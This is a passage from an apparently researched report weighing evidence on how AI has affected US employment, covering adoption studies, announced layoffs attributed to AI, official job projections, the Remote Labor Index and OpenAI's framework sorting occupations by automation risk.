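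Over the two years after adoption, heavy adopters employed on average 10.2 per cent more people than comparable companies, and 12 per cent more entry-level staff. They had more engineers, salespeople and administrators, and 6 per cent more customer-service staff. Lighter adopters showed no measurable difference. The researchers measured growth relative to other companies, so lighter adopters may have grown as fast as their comparison group, although Fortune (2026) describes the result as no headcount growth at all.

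The researchers compared each adopter with companies in the same spending group that adopted AI later, not with companies that avoided it. They used only the months before the later adopters started, and they adjusted for differences between sectors. For example, a heavy adopter that began in January 2023 could be compared with one that began in January 2024, but only for 2023.

They chose this method because adopters were unusual companies to begin with. The typical adopter had grown by 6 per cent in the year before it adopted AI, while the typical company that never adopted had grown by 1.6 per cent. A third of adopters had venture capital, compared with less than a tenth of the others. Heavy adopters were 12.6 per cent ahead of companies that never adopted, but they were already growing faster before they bought AI.

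Comparing early adopters with later ones removes much of this bias, but probably not all of it. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in March, then buys coding tools and starts recruiting in April. A similar start-up raises its money and buys the same tools a year later. The two grow at the same rate until March, so they look like a fair match, but the investors' money caused both the first start-up's hiring and its AI spending.

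The researchers checked whether the groups' headcounts moved together before adoption, as they should have if the groups were well matched. For heavy adopters, the headcounts differed significantly in three of the 11 earlier months tested, which gives some reason for concern. At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce about one such month in twenty, although neighbouring months are not independent.

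The size of the later gap is also hard to attribute to AI alone. The 10.2 per cent is an average over the whole period, and by the eighteenth month heavy adopters were about 32 per cent ahead. They had 27 employees on average, so a gap of that size means eight or nine extra people, costing more than $1 million a year at the group's average salary. A company of that size with average spending was initially paying about $900 a month for AI. A successful product or a new investment seems more likely to explain much of the gap, although software that cheap could have brought in enough business to pay for the new staff, and some companies probably spent more on it later.

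The gains were also statistically clear in only one sector, information, which includes software, internet and media companies. Ramp's customers are not typical American employers either, and the study counts employees but not freelancers. Kharazian and colleagues cite earlier research by Stevens, also using Ramp data, which found that companies that had relied on online freelancers spent less on them as they adopted AI. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent only about three cents more on AI. A company could therefore add employees while buying less work from freelancers.

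Even if AI caused all the growth at heavy adopters, total employment might not have risen. Suppose two software companies each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 105 employees, while its rival shrinks to 95. The adopter is then 10.5 per cent larger than its rival, which is about the gap in the study, but together they still employ 200 people. The comparison group comes from the same sectors as the adopters, so it may well include some of their competitors.

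The number of jobs involved is small. The 1,664 heavy adopters had about 44,000 employees, so a 10.2 per cent gain is roughly 4,500 jobs. The lighter adopters were much larger companies, with about 770,000 employees in total. The study estimated that their employment fell by 0.6 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but would amount to about 4,600 jobs. These totals are rough, because the study gives a company of ten people as much weight as one of a thousand. Still, growth at most of the heavy adopters is compatible with no growth in total employment across all adopters.

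Other studies of adopters have found losses. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* describes research in which junior employment at companies that advertised jobs dedicated to generative AI began to fall behind that at other companies in 2023. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that small adopters fell below their own earlier growth trends. These studies define adoption differently and cover different companies, so they do not strictly contradict the Ramp result, but they make generalising from it risky.

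Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between two otherwise similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. That may be good advice even if AI did not cause that employer's growth, since a beginner benefits from joining an expanding company.

### How Challenger counts cuts blamed on AI

The Challenger, Gray & Christmas tally of announced cuts relies on the reasons employers give. CME Group (2026) notes that the tally draws on mass lay-off data from state labour departments and advises readers to treat it with caution. Some announced cuts never happen (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026).

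Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all the cuts they announced. They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Challenger has counted 214,218 such cuts since it began tracking AI as a reason in 2023, and two-thirds of them came in 2026.

Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced job cuts for all reasons through November, 41 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Cuts not attributed to AI fell by about half, from 1.12 million to 550,000. Much of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025.

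If employers had begun to blame AI for cuts they would previously have explained differently, cuts attributed to AI would rise and other cuts would fall. The figures for technology companies fit this pattern. Their announced cuts rose by about 25,000 from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, while cuts attributed to AI across all industries rose by about 88,000. Technology companies were the main ones citing AI for most of 2026. If they accounted for two-thirds of the increase, their cuts for other reasons fell by more than 30,000. Relabelling could explain some of that fall, but the other reasons may also have become less common as companies finished undoing their pandemic hiring.

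Monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to be a good measure of how fast AI is taking over work. The share of announced cuts attributed to AI rose from 7 per cent in January to a record 40 per cent in May, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). The number of these cuts then fell to 1,265 in October before jumping to 20,992 in November.

A few large announcements can cause swings like these. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most of any industry. That month Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. Ohio employers announced 15,790 cuts in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier, so Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of the rise. Many of the people affected will still have their jobs for years, so those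 jobs should not yet count as losses caused by AI.

Procter & Gamble gave several reasons for its cuts, which also complicates Challenger's tally. Challenger appears to put each cut in only one category, since Human Resources Director adds the cuts attributed to AI to those attributed to economic conditions to get a combined total. AI's share could therefore look too large or too small, depending on which reason Challenger treats as the main one.

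### AI-washing

In February 2026, Altman was already saying that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). He said he didn't know "the exact percentage", so his remarks are a reason to subtract some layoffs from Challenger's total, but they don't show how many.

Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab thinks some are using AI to cover for weak revenue and profit margins, after failing to adjust to cautious customers and international tensions. Investors may react more calmly to lay-offs that sound like progress. David Stout, who runs the AI company WebAI, says technology founders are under pressure to justify their enormous spending on AI.

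In a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February, nearly 90 per cent of executives in four countries said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. This makes it unlikely that AI was a common cause of lay-offs in that period. However, Challenger counted most of its AI-related cuts after the survey came out, and a minority of companies could have made all of them if those companies were large.

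Employers can also understate AI's role. A company may fear bad publicity or trouble with its remaining staff if it admits that software is replacing people, so it may call the cuts a restructuring. AI could therefore have caused more lay-offs than Challenger's total shows, even though AI-washing probably inflates that total.

### Replaced work, AI spending and reorganisation

Whether a lay-off counts as a job lost to AI depends on what the employer would have done without AI. In the simplest case, software takes over the work and the employer no longer needs the person. Andy Jassy predicted this kind of job loss at Amazon in 2025. These jobs count as gross losses from AI if the software turns out to be good enough. Wallstreetcn reports that about half of the companies that had cut customer-service jobs because of AI were planning to hire people again, as the automated service had quality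 problems.

A company can also lay people off to pay for AI that does none of their work. Meta began cutting 8,000 jobs in May 2026 while increasing its spending on AI. If each of those employees cost $300,000 a year, for example, the cuts would free $2.4 billion a year for chips and data centres. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas sees this as the main explanation for the cuts, according to Wallstreetcn. He said AI had not fully replaced the jobs, and that companies were moving money from pay to computing power and servers. The Decoder also reports that some companies had redirected money from workers to AI hardware.

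If Meta cut a job that it would have kept had it not been buying chips, then AI caused the loss, even if AI cannot do that job. A count of the jobs that AI investment creates, such as those of the electricians who build Meta's data centres, should also include the jobs that companies cut to pay for that investment. Those losses may be easier to reverse than losses to automation, because a company that stops expanding its data centres could afford to hire again.

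Amazon, by contrast, attributed its 16,000 lay-offs to removing layers of management, which Meta was also doing. A company that had grown too fast might do this with or without AI, and such cuts should not count as jobs lost to AI. But Jassy's forecast makes it hard to tell whether Amazon's cuts were of this kind. If AI helped each manager supervise more people, it would have contributed to the reorganisation even if nobody mentioned it.

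An outsider cannot divide Meta's 8,000 cuts between AI spending and reorganisation, and Meta may not be able to do so either. The total can also vary widely depending on which cuts count as caused by AI. Nobody has measured how many of the 214,218 cuts were due to automation and how many to spending on AI, but if each caused a third, gross losses would be about 71,000 counting automation alone and about 143,000 counting both.

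The November cuts may reflect automation more than earlier ones did. Andy Challenger said consumer-products companies and insurers were tying AI to long-term plans for "how the work gets done". Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most on record for the industry, and Allstate cited AI as a factor. Insurers employ many people to process claims and documents, and have less reason than Meta to cut staff in order to buy chips.

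### White-collar work before ChatGPT

Employers do not announce weak hiring or give a reason for it, so researchers have to infer the cause from its timing and from which workers it affects. The multi-university study that The Decoder cited on programmers and copywriters is *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, which Morgan Frank and four colleagues updated in October 2026. Its unemployment data cover 22 broad occupational groups and do not single out programmers or copywriters.

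The researchers began with monthly claims for unemployment insurance from January 2015 to October 2025. State agencies record each claimant's most recent occupation group. The researchers divided the number of claimants in each group by the number of people employed in it, which gives a rough measure of the risk that someone in that kind of work will be claiming benefits. They compared groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, from construction with the fewest to computing and mathematics with the most.

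People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others. Their advantage grew during the pandemic, when many of them could work from home, and began to shrink early in 2022. It disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. But the risk in the most exposed occupations started rising before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards. If AI had been the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more companies used better models.

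GitHub's Copilot, an earlier AI tool that helps programmers write code, is unlikely to explain the timing. It became publicly available in June 2022, after the rise had begun, and it can't account for a similar rise among office administrators and engineers. But in California and Washington, where much of the technology industry is based, the risk for computing workers rose after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could not rule out that AI contributed there.

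Unemployment claims miss graduates who have never had a job, so the researchers also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier classes at getting jobs highly exposed to AI, but they had started falling behind before ChatGPT was released. They were also falling behind in getting well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the whole job market had become harder for graduates, although well-paid jobs and exposed jobs overlap.

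The researchers also used three million course syllabuses to estimate how closely each graduate's studies matched tasks that AI can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses matched those tasks more closely found their first jobs slightly faster. If AI had made their skills worthless, they should have taken longer. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from unemployment claims, because the syllabuses end in 2017 and stronger students may have chosen those courses.

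The study provides strong evidence that something other than AI started the decline. It provides weaker evidence on whether AI later made the decline worse, because unemployment claims are a poor measure of hires that were never made, and the data end before 2026.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and taxes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and raised them more steeply than it had in four decades. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and investors less willing to pay for companies whose profits are far in the future. Software start-ups depend heavily on such investors, so they are likely to cut back early.

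Frank and his colleagues tested whether interest rates could explain the unemployment pattern. When they left rates out of their statistical model, exposed occupations seemed to suffer a large setback after ChatGPT's release. This apparent effect became statistically insignificant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond to rates differently from other occupations.

It is hard to separate the two explanations with this test because interest rates rose at nearly the same time as ChatGPT was released. The Fed's main rate was below 2.5 per cent from 2015 until the summer of 2022, and above 3.5 per cent from ChatGPT's release until the data end. A model with only one such episode can easily attribute to interest rates the effects of anything else that changed in 2022.

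Companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring. When people shopped, worked and socialised online in 2020 and 2021, technology companies hired as if the boom would last. Job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A company that recruited three years' worth of developers in 18 months may hire very few for some time, even if it has no plans to use AI.

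A less familiar possible cause is an American tax rule that took effect in 2022. Companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software developers' salaries, in the year they paid it, and had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers in the United States would have no profit, but it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year. It would owe tax on at least $800,000, which is at least $168,000 at the federal rate of 21 per cent. Frank and his colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

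The Harvard economist David Deming favours remote work as an explanation, which fits the link Fairlie and Wu found among graduates. He told OPB that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release.

*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, examined whether job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI had fallen unusually far since ChatGPT's release, and found little sign of a distinct effect. According to Frank and his colleagues, New York Fed researchers also found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations had declined at similar rates. That counts against the idea that AI replaces beginners first, although advertisements don't show who gets the job.

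### Evidence for AI after allowing for other causes

Economists who still suspect AI have tested several of these explanations. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, looked at occupations that involve a lot of programming. Employment in these occupations grew by just under 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT, and The Decoder reports that the rate has since nearly halved. Crane and Soto calculated how much of the slowdown to expect from coders working in struggling industries. The industries' troubles did not explain it, which suggests that something had affected coders in particular.

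That result weakens the explanation that coders were just caught in a slump among technology companies. It doesn't rule out that banks and retailers had also hired too many coders, or that hiring slowed because a tax rule made developers more expensive in every industry. The number of coders also kept growing, though more slowly. If 100 coders would have become 116 after three years at the old rate but became 108 instead, there would be eight fewer jobs than expected even though employment had risen by eight.

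*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from the team behind the Stanford payroll study, addresses the interest-rate argument using earlier estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Occupations exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs also did worse than average, both in occupations that were more sensitive to rates and in those that were less sensitive.

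This appears to conflict with Frank's result, in which exposed occupations did worse as rates rose. Both findings could be right if Frank's result reflects something else that happened as rates rose, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The earlier estimates cover workers of all ages, so they could miss an effect on junior workers, whose hiring employers may cut first when rates rise.

Later data have strengthened the Stanford argument. By June 2026, employment among young workers in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed ones. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement* that the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs, or control for sensitivity to interest rates and for remote work. The gap also kept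 widening long after interest rates had peaked. Exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall did more than reverse a temporary boom.

However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. Young people in exposed jobs are more likely to have degrees, so a bad job market for all graduates would make exposed occupations look worse even if AI had no effect. Frank and his colleagues favour this interpretation. But controlling for education could hide part of a real effect, because AI may have contributed to the bad market for graduates.

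Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that they have not proved that AI caused the gap. The gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. When they adjust for overall hiring at each company, the size of the result depends more on how they set up the analysis.

With such an adjustment, the decline in their earlier data became notable only in 2024, whereas the white-collar shortfall of 1.5 million jobs includes losses from April 2023 onwards. The 2023 losses fit higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom better than they fit AI. AI is a more plausible cause of the losses since 2024, although high interest rates can hold back hiring for a year or more after they peak. If AI caused a fifth of the shortfall, or about 300,000 missing jobs, most of them since 2024, those losses would outweigh the gains in data-centre construction. The evidence on young workers makes that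 possible but doesn't establish it.

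## Whether the record so far says what comes next

Altman's post covers only the period up to July 2026, and he still expects AI to take over many current jobs. Even if AI has brought a small net gain so far, that is a poor guide to the future, because the numbers of jobs created and removed can both be much larger than the gain and grow at different rates. Suppose AI creates 25,000 jobs a month and removes 20,000. If the number created then grows by a fifth each year while the number removed doubles, the monthly balance turns negative in a little over five months.

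Some economists expect the numbers of jobs AI creates and removes to change slowly, as they did with earlier technologies. Others argue that AI has improved so quickly that employment data from 2025 and early 2026 reflect the effects of much weaker systems than today's.

### Earlier technologies and new occupations

OpenAI (2025) argues from history, citing a study of 1940 to 2018 which found that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Machines removed much work over that period, and people moved into jobs nobody had foreseen.

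If slightly more than half of all jobs were new after 78 years, the share of new jobs rose by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, which would be roughly a million jobs a year in today's workforce. That is some reason to think the economy could absorb the loss of a million jobs a year, but much less reason to think it could absorb the loss of three or four million.

The labour economist Guy Berger expects something close to the historical pattern. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), he is "reasonably confident" that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and for longer. He expects large gross job losses and gains, with falling wages and costly job changes for many people. He expects the whole process to take years and probably decades, but individual occupations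 may change quickly once AI starts to affect them.

Berger also asks what an economy with very fast growth and mass unemployment would do with everything it produced. If people and governments want the extra output, it has to be sold, delivered and supervised, and people may do some of that work. But the extra output could also be mostly data centres and other equipment that need few workers once running. Berger lists a shift towards industries that use more capital and less labour as one way AI may already be affecting jobs.

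### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, puts American employment at 176.2 million jobs in 2035, 5.9 million more than in 2025. That growth of 3.5 per cent is about a third of the previous decade's rate. The Bureau expects private health care and social assistance to gain more than 2.2 million jobs, mainly because the population is ageing. It expects office and administrative occupations to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 per cent, the largest fall of any major group, partly because of AI and other automation.

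Occupations highly exposed to AI are not always projected to shrink. TechInformed points out that the Bureau rates both customer-service representatives and web developers as very highly exposed, but expects customer-service jobs to fall by 141,800, or 5 per cent, and web-developer jobs to grow by nearly 4 per cent.

The Bureau assumes full employment when it projects total employment, so the rising total is not evidence about whether AI will reduce employment. The Bureau estimates how many people will be in the labour force in 2035 and assumes that nearly all of them will have work. If AI removed ten million office jobs, the same method would still produce roughly the same total, with those people in other occupations.

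The Bureau adjusts its projections for AI only in occupations where its analysts find convincing evidence of a change. They use research on exposure to AI to decide which occupations to examine, and otherwise assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau accepts that AI could speed up productivity growth, but has no data on how the effect would differ between industries. It warns that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

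The Bureau's projected loss of office jobs may be too small, even as a projection of existing trends. Customer service and secretarial work, both part of the office group, lost about 815,000 jobs between the start of 2023 and the summer of 2026, more than the Bureau expects the whole group to lose in ten years. The two figures may come from different surveys, and some of the recent fall may have been a correction after the pandemic, but a sharp slowdown in losses would be surprising while AI is improving.

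Jamaica Gleaner (2026) quotes Emily Rolen, an economist at the Bureau, who attributes the weak projections for office jobs in the last several rounds to technology that raises productivity and limits the demand for workers. Someone who expects this trend to continue can therefore accept the loss of 752,100 jobs, or even twice as many, as part of it.

### How fast AI has improved at whole projects

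Employment figures lag behind the technology. A company might test an AI system in autumn 2025, start using it in spring 2026 and advertise fewer jobs that summer. That summer's employment data would then reflect what AI could do nearly a year earlier.

The Remote Labor Index, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives an idea of how much AI changed in that time. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, had already completed. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds, with five animations of its features. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

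The AI receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2, released in November, raised the best score to 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

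Better testing conditions account for some of the early improvement. Systems in the first round had an hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software. By mid-2026 the testers allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications and had a second AI criticise the work before submission. But the preceding version of Fable had already scored 17.9 per cent in the same Anthropic table, well above the 2025 level, and the latest model more than doubled that score.

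The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project had taken a person increased. Systems could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a professional hours, but they failed at tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. A job whose projects take weeks therefore isn't necessarily safe from AI.

Mazeika and colleagues also challenge the historical argument. Like Amodei, who warns of lasting job loss, they think AI might learn both the old work and the new, unlike an electronic calculator. If they are right, the occupations that emerged between 1940 and 2018 are weak evidence about the future, because no general-purpose machine could compete with people for that work.

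### From finished projects to lost jobs

The test's projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and lean heavily towards design, video and other work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. The test leaves out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client. A score of 41.3 per cent therefore does not mean that AI can replace 41.3 per cent of workers, even among freelancers.

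Most jobs include a lot of work that the test leaves out. A designer may spend days finding out what a client wants, then change the design after the first meeting. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even very high scores would mostly show that people can hand well-defined tasks to AI. Workers would then spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

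Checking also limits how much time AI saves. Suppose an agency has 100 projects that each take a person 20 hours, or 2,000 hours altogether. It gives them all to AI, and an employee spends two hours checking each result. If 41 are good enough and people have to redo the other 59 from scratch, the agency still needs 1,380 hours of human work, a saving of only 31 per cent even though AI succeeded at 41 per cent of the projects. Whether the agency then employs fewer people depends on how much more work it attracts by lowering its prices.

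The market the projects came from is also tiny compared with total employment. Upwork (2026) told investors that clients bought $914 million of services through its platform in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's sales would be less than 0.05 per cent of what American employers pay in annual wages, and many of Upwork's freelancers live outside the United States.

Freelance work is a useful place to look for early effects of AI, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop placing orders. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers and 2.3 million contracts. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to AI. Clients also gave less weight to freelancers' experience and ratings, and more to their hourly rate.

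A fall of 7 per cent is modest, but the data end in March 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent. The study therefore can't show how clients respond to a system that completes ten times as many projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that some demand is moving to new work instead of disappearing, though both companies benefit if customers believe that.

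The test scores are no easier to extrapolate than the employment data. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score doubled about every three months on average. It can double only once more before it approaches 100 per cent, and the projects that AI still fails may be the hardest to automate.

### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

OpenAI tried to connect what AI can do with what might happen to employment. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by asking three questions:

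- Can AI do a meaningful share of the work?
- Is a person still essential for the remaining tasks, because the job involves physical action, legal responsibility or a personal relationship?
- If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to keep as many people employed?

If AI can do little of the work, the job goes into the group with less immediate change. If AI can do a lot of the work and demand would grow enough, the job could grow. If demand would not grow enough, the job will "reorganize" when a person remains essential, and is at high risk of automation when a person does not.

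| Group | Share of jobs | Number of jobs | Work time AI could affect | Work time with matching ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 million | 90% | 24% | +0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 35 million | 67% | 15% | +0.3 points |
| Could grow | 12% | 18 million | 72% | 23% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | 27% | 6% | +0.6 points |

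OpenAI stresses that these are not forecasts of how many jobs will disappear. Still, they fit poorly with its chief executive's optimism, because the two groups in which employment may fall contain 62 million jobs, more than three times as many as the group that could grow. This does not imply a net loss, since the framework does not estimate how large the gain or loss in each group would be. It also covers only existing occupations, and it puts electricians among jobs with less immediate change even though data-centre construction has increased demand for them.

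Unemployment has not yet followed the pattern expected under the framework. It rose by the same amount in high-risk jobs as in jobs that could grow, and it rose most in the jobs where Richmond expected the least change. However, the figures end before the models of mid-2026 appeared.

Richmond finds support for the framework in ChatGPT use, which is more than three times as common in high-risk work as in jobs with less immediate change. But AI can also do more than three times as much of the high-risk work. In both groups, people use ChatGPT for about a quarter of the work AI could do. The share is slightly higher, nearly a third, in jobs that could grow. These figures are decent evidence that people use ChatGPT where it is useful, but they do not help separate jobs that will shrink from jobs that will grow.

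OpenAI's figures come only from consumers' use of ChatGPT in the second half of 2025, so they probably understate how much employers use AI. The data don't show users' occupations, so OpenAI matches their conversations to tasks and then works out which occupations involve those tasks.

The weakest part of the framework is its estimate of demand. Richmond asked OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 models how much more of a service people would buy over two to three years if it became 10 per cent cheaper. For teachers, the models gave elasticities between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study that Richmond cites as a check found 0.72. Both estimates are below 1, so the conclusion for teachers would be the same, but an error of that size could move an occupation with an elasticity near 1 into a different group.

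The sorting is uncertain. Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should put them in the group that could grow, but OpenAI's public summary gives them as an example of a job that will reorganise. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on work. It promised a technical appendix with further checks of the method.

### Customer service as a test case

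Customer service illustrates the framework. On the first question, Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do almost all the tasks of someone who deals with customers online or by phone. On the second, the job usually needs no licence or physical presence. Many customers prefer to talk to a person, but the framework excludes general preferences of that kind by design.

It is less clear how much demand for customer service would grow. People contact a parcel company because their parcel is late, and few would do so more often because each call cost the company less. The company might use some of the savings to shorten waiting times or answer calls at night. If demand still grew too little, customer service would belong in the high-risk group.

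The number of jobs lost depends on how much cheaper the service becomes. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and wages are the only cost, a 10 per cent fall in price raises demand by about 5 per cent while each worker handles 11 per cent more, so employment falls by between 5 and 6 per cent. That is close to the Bureau's projection for the whole decade to 2035. If AI instead took over half the work, the price would halve and employment would fall by 29 per cent, or about 800,000 jobs.

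If customers refused to deal with AI, the answer to the second question would change and customer service would move to the group of jobs that will reorganise, where employment could still fall. Demand would have to be much stronger for it to join the jobs that could grow.

### Evidence to look for by 2029

The Bureau's projection for office jobs, a rough benchmark, implies that the whole group would lose about 225,000 jobs between 2025 and 2028 if the decline were spread evenly. At their recent pace, customer service and secretarial work alone would lose about 680,000 in three years. A loss between those figures would suggest that the Bureau had underestimated an existing trend. A much larger loss would suggest that the trend itself had changed, especially if former office workers could not find other jobs. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6 to 4.0 per cent in the year to June 2026 but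 was still below the national rate.

Employment figures will be more informative if economists can also see how much companies use AI. If people used it for half of the work in OpenAI's high-risk group, up from about a quarter, and employment there held steady, that would be strong evidence that the pattern so far will continue. If employment held steady but use barely grew, the effect of heavier use would still be untested. McCrory's forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by the summer of 2027 could come true in either case.

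Upwork may provide an earlier answer. If a system that can finish two projects in five is a real substitute for freelancers, demand for design and video work should fall by much more than the 7 per cent that Siddiq and Zhang found. Losses should also spread to experienced freelancers, who have so far done better than beginners. If clients keep hiring freelancers while test scores approach 100 per cent, the test must leave out parts of the job that matter a great deal.

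Berger expects the business cycle to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment, so a general rise in unemployment during a recession in 2027 or 2028 would not by itself support either side. Economists would need to check whether jobs exposed to AI did worse than in earlier recessions, and whether they came back afterwards.

The two arguments differ most clearly over who will do new work such as adapting models and labelling data. If demand for this work keeps growing and companies keep hiring people to do it, AI will be following the historical pattern. If companies soon give the work to other AI systems instead, new occupations will not make up for the lost ones as they did after 1940.
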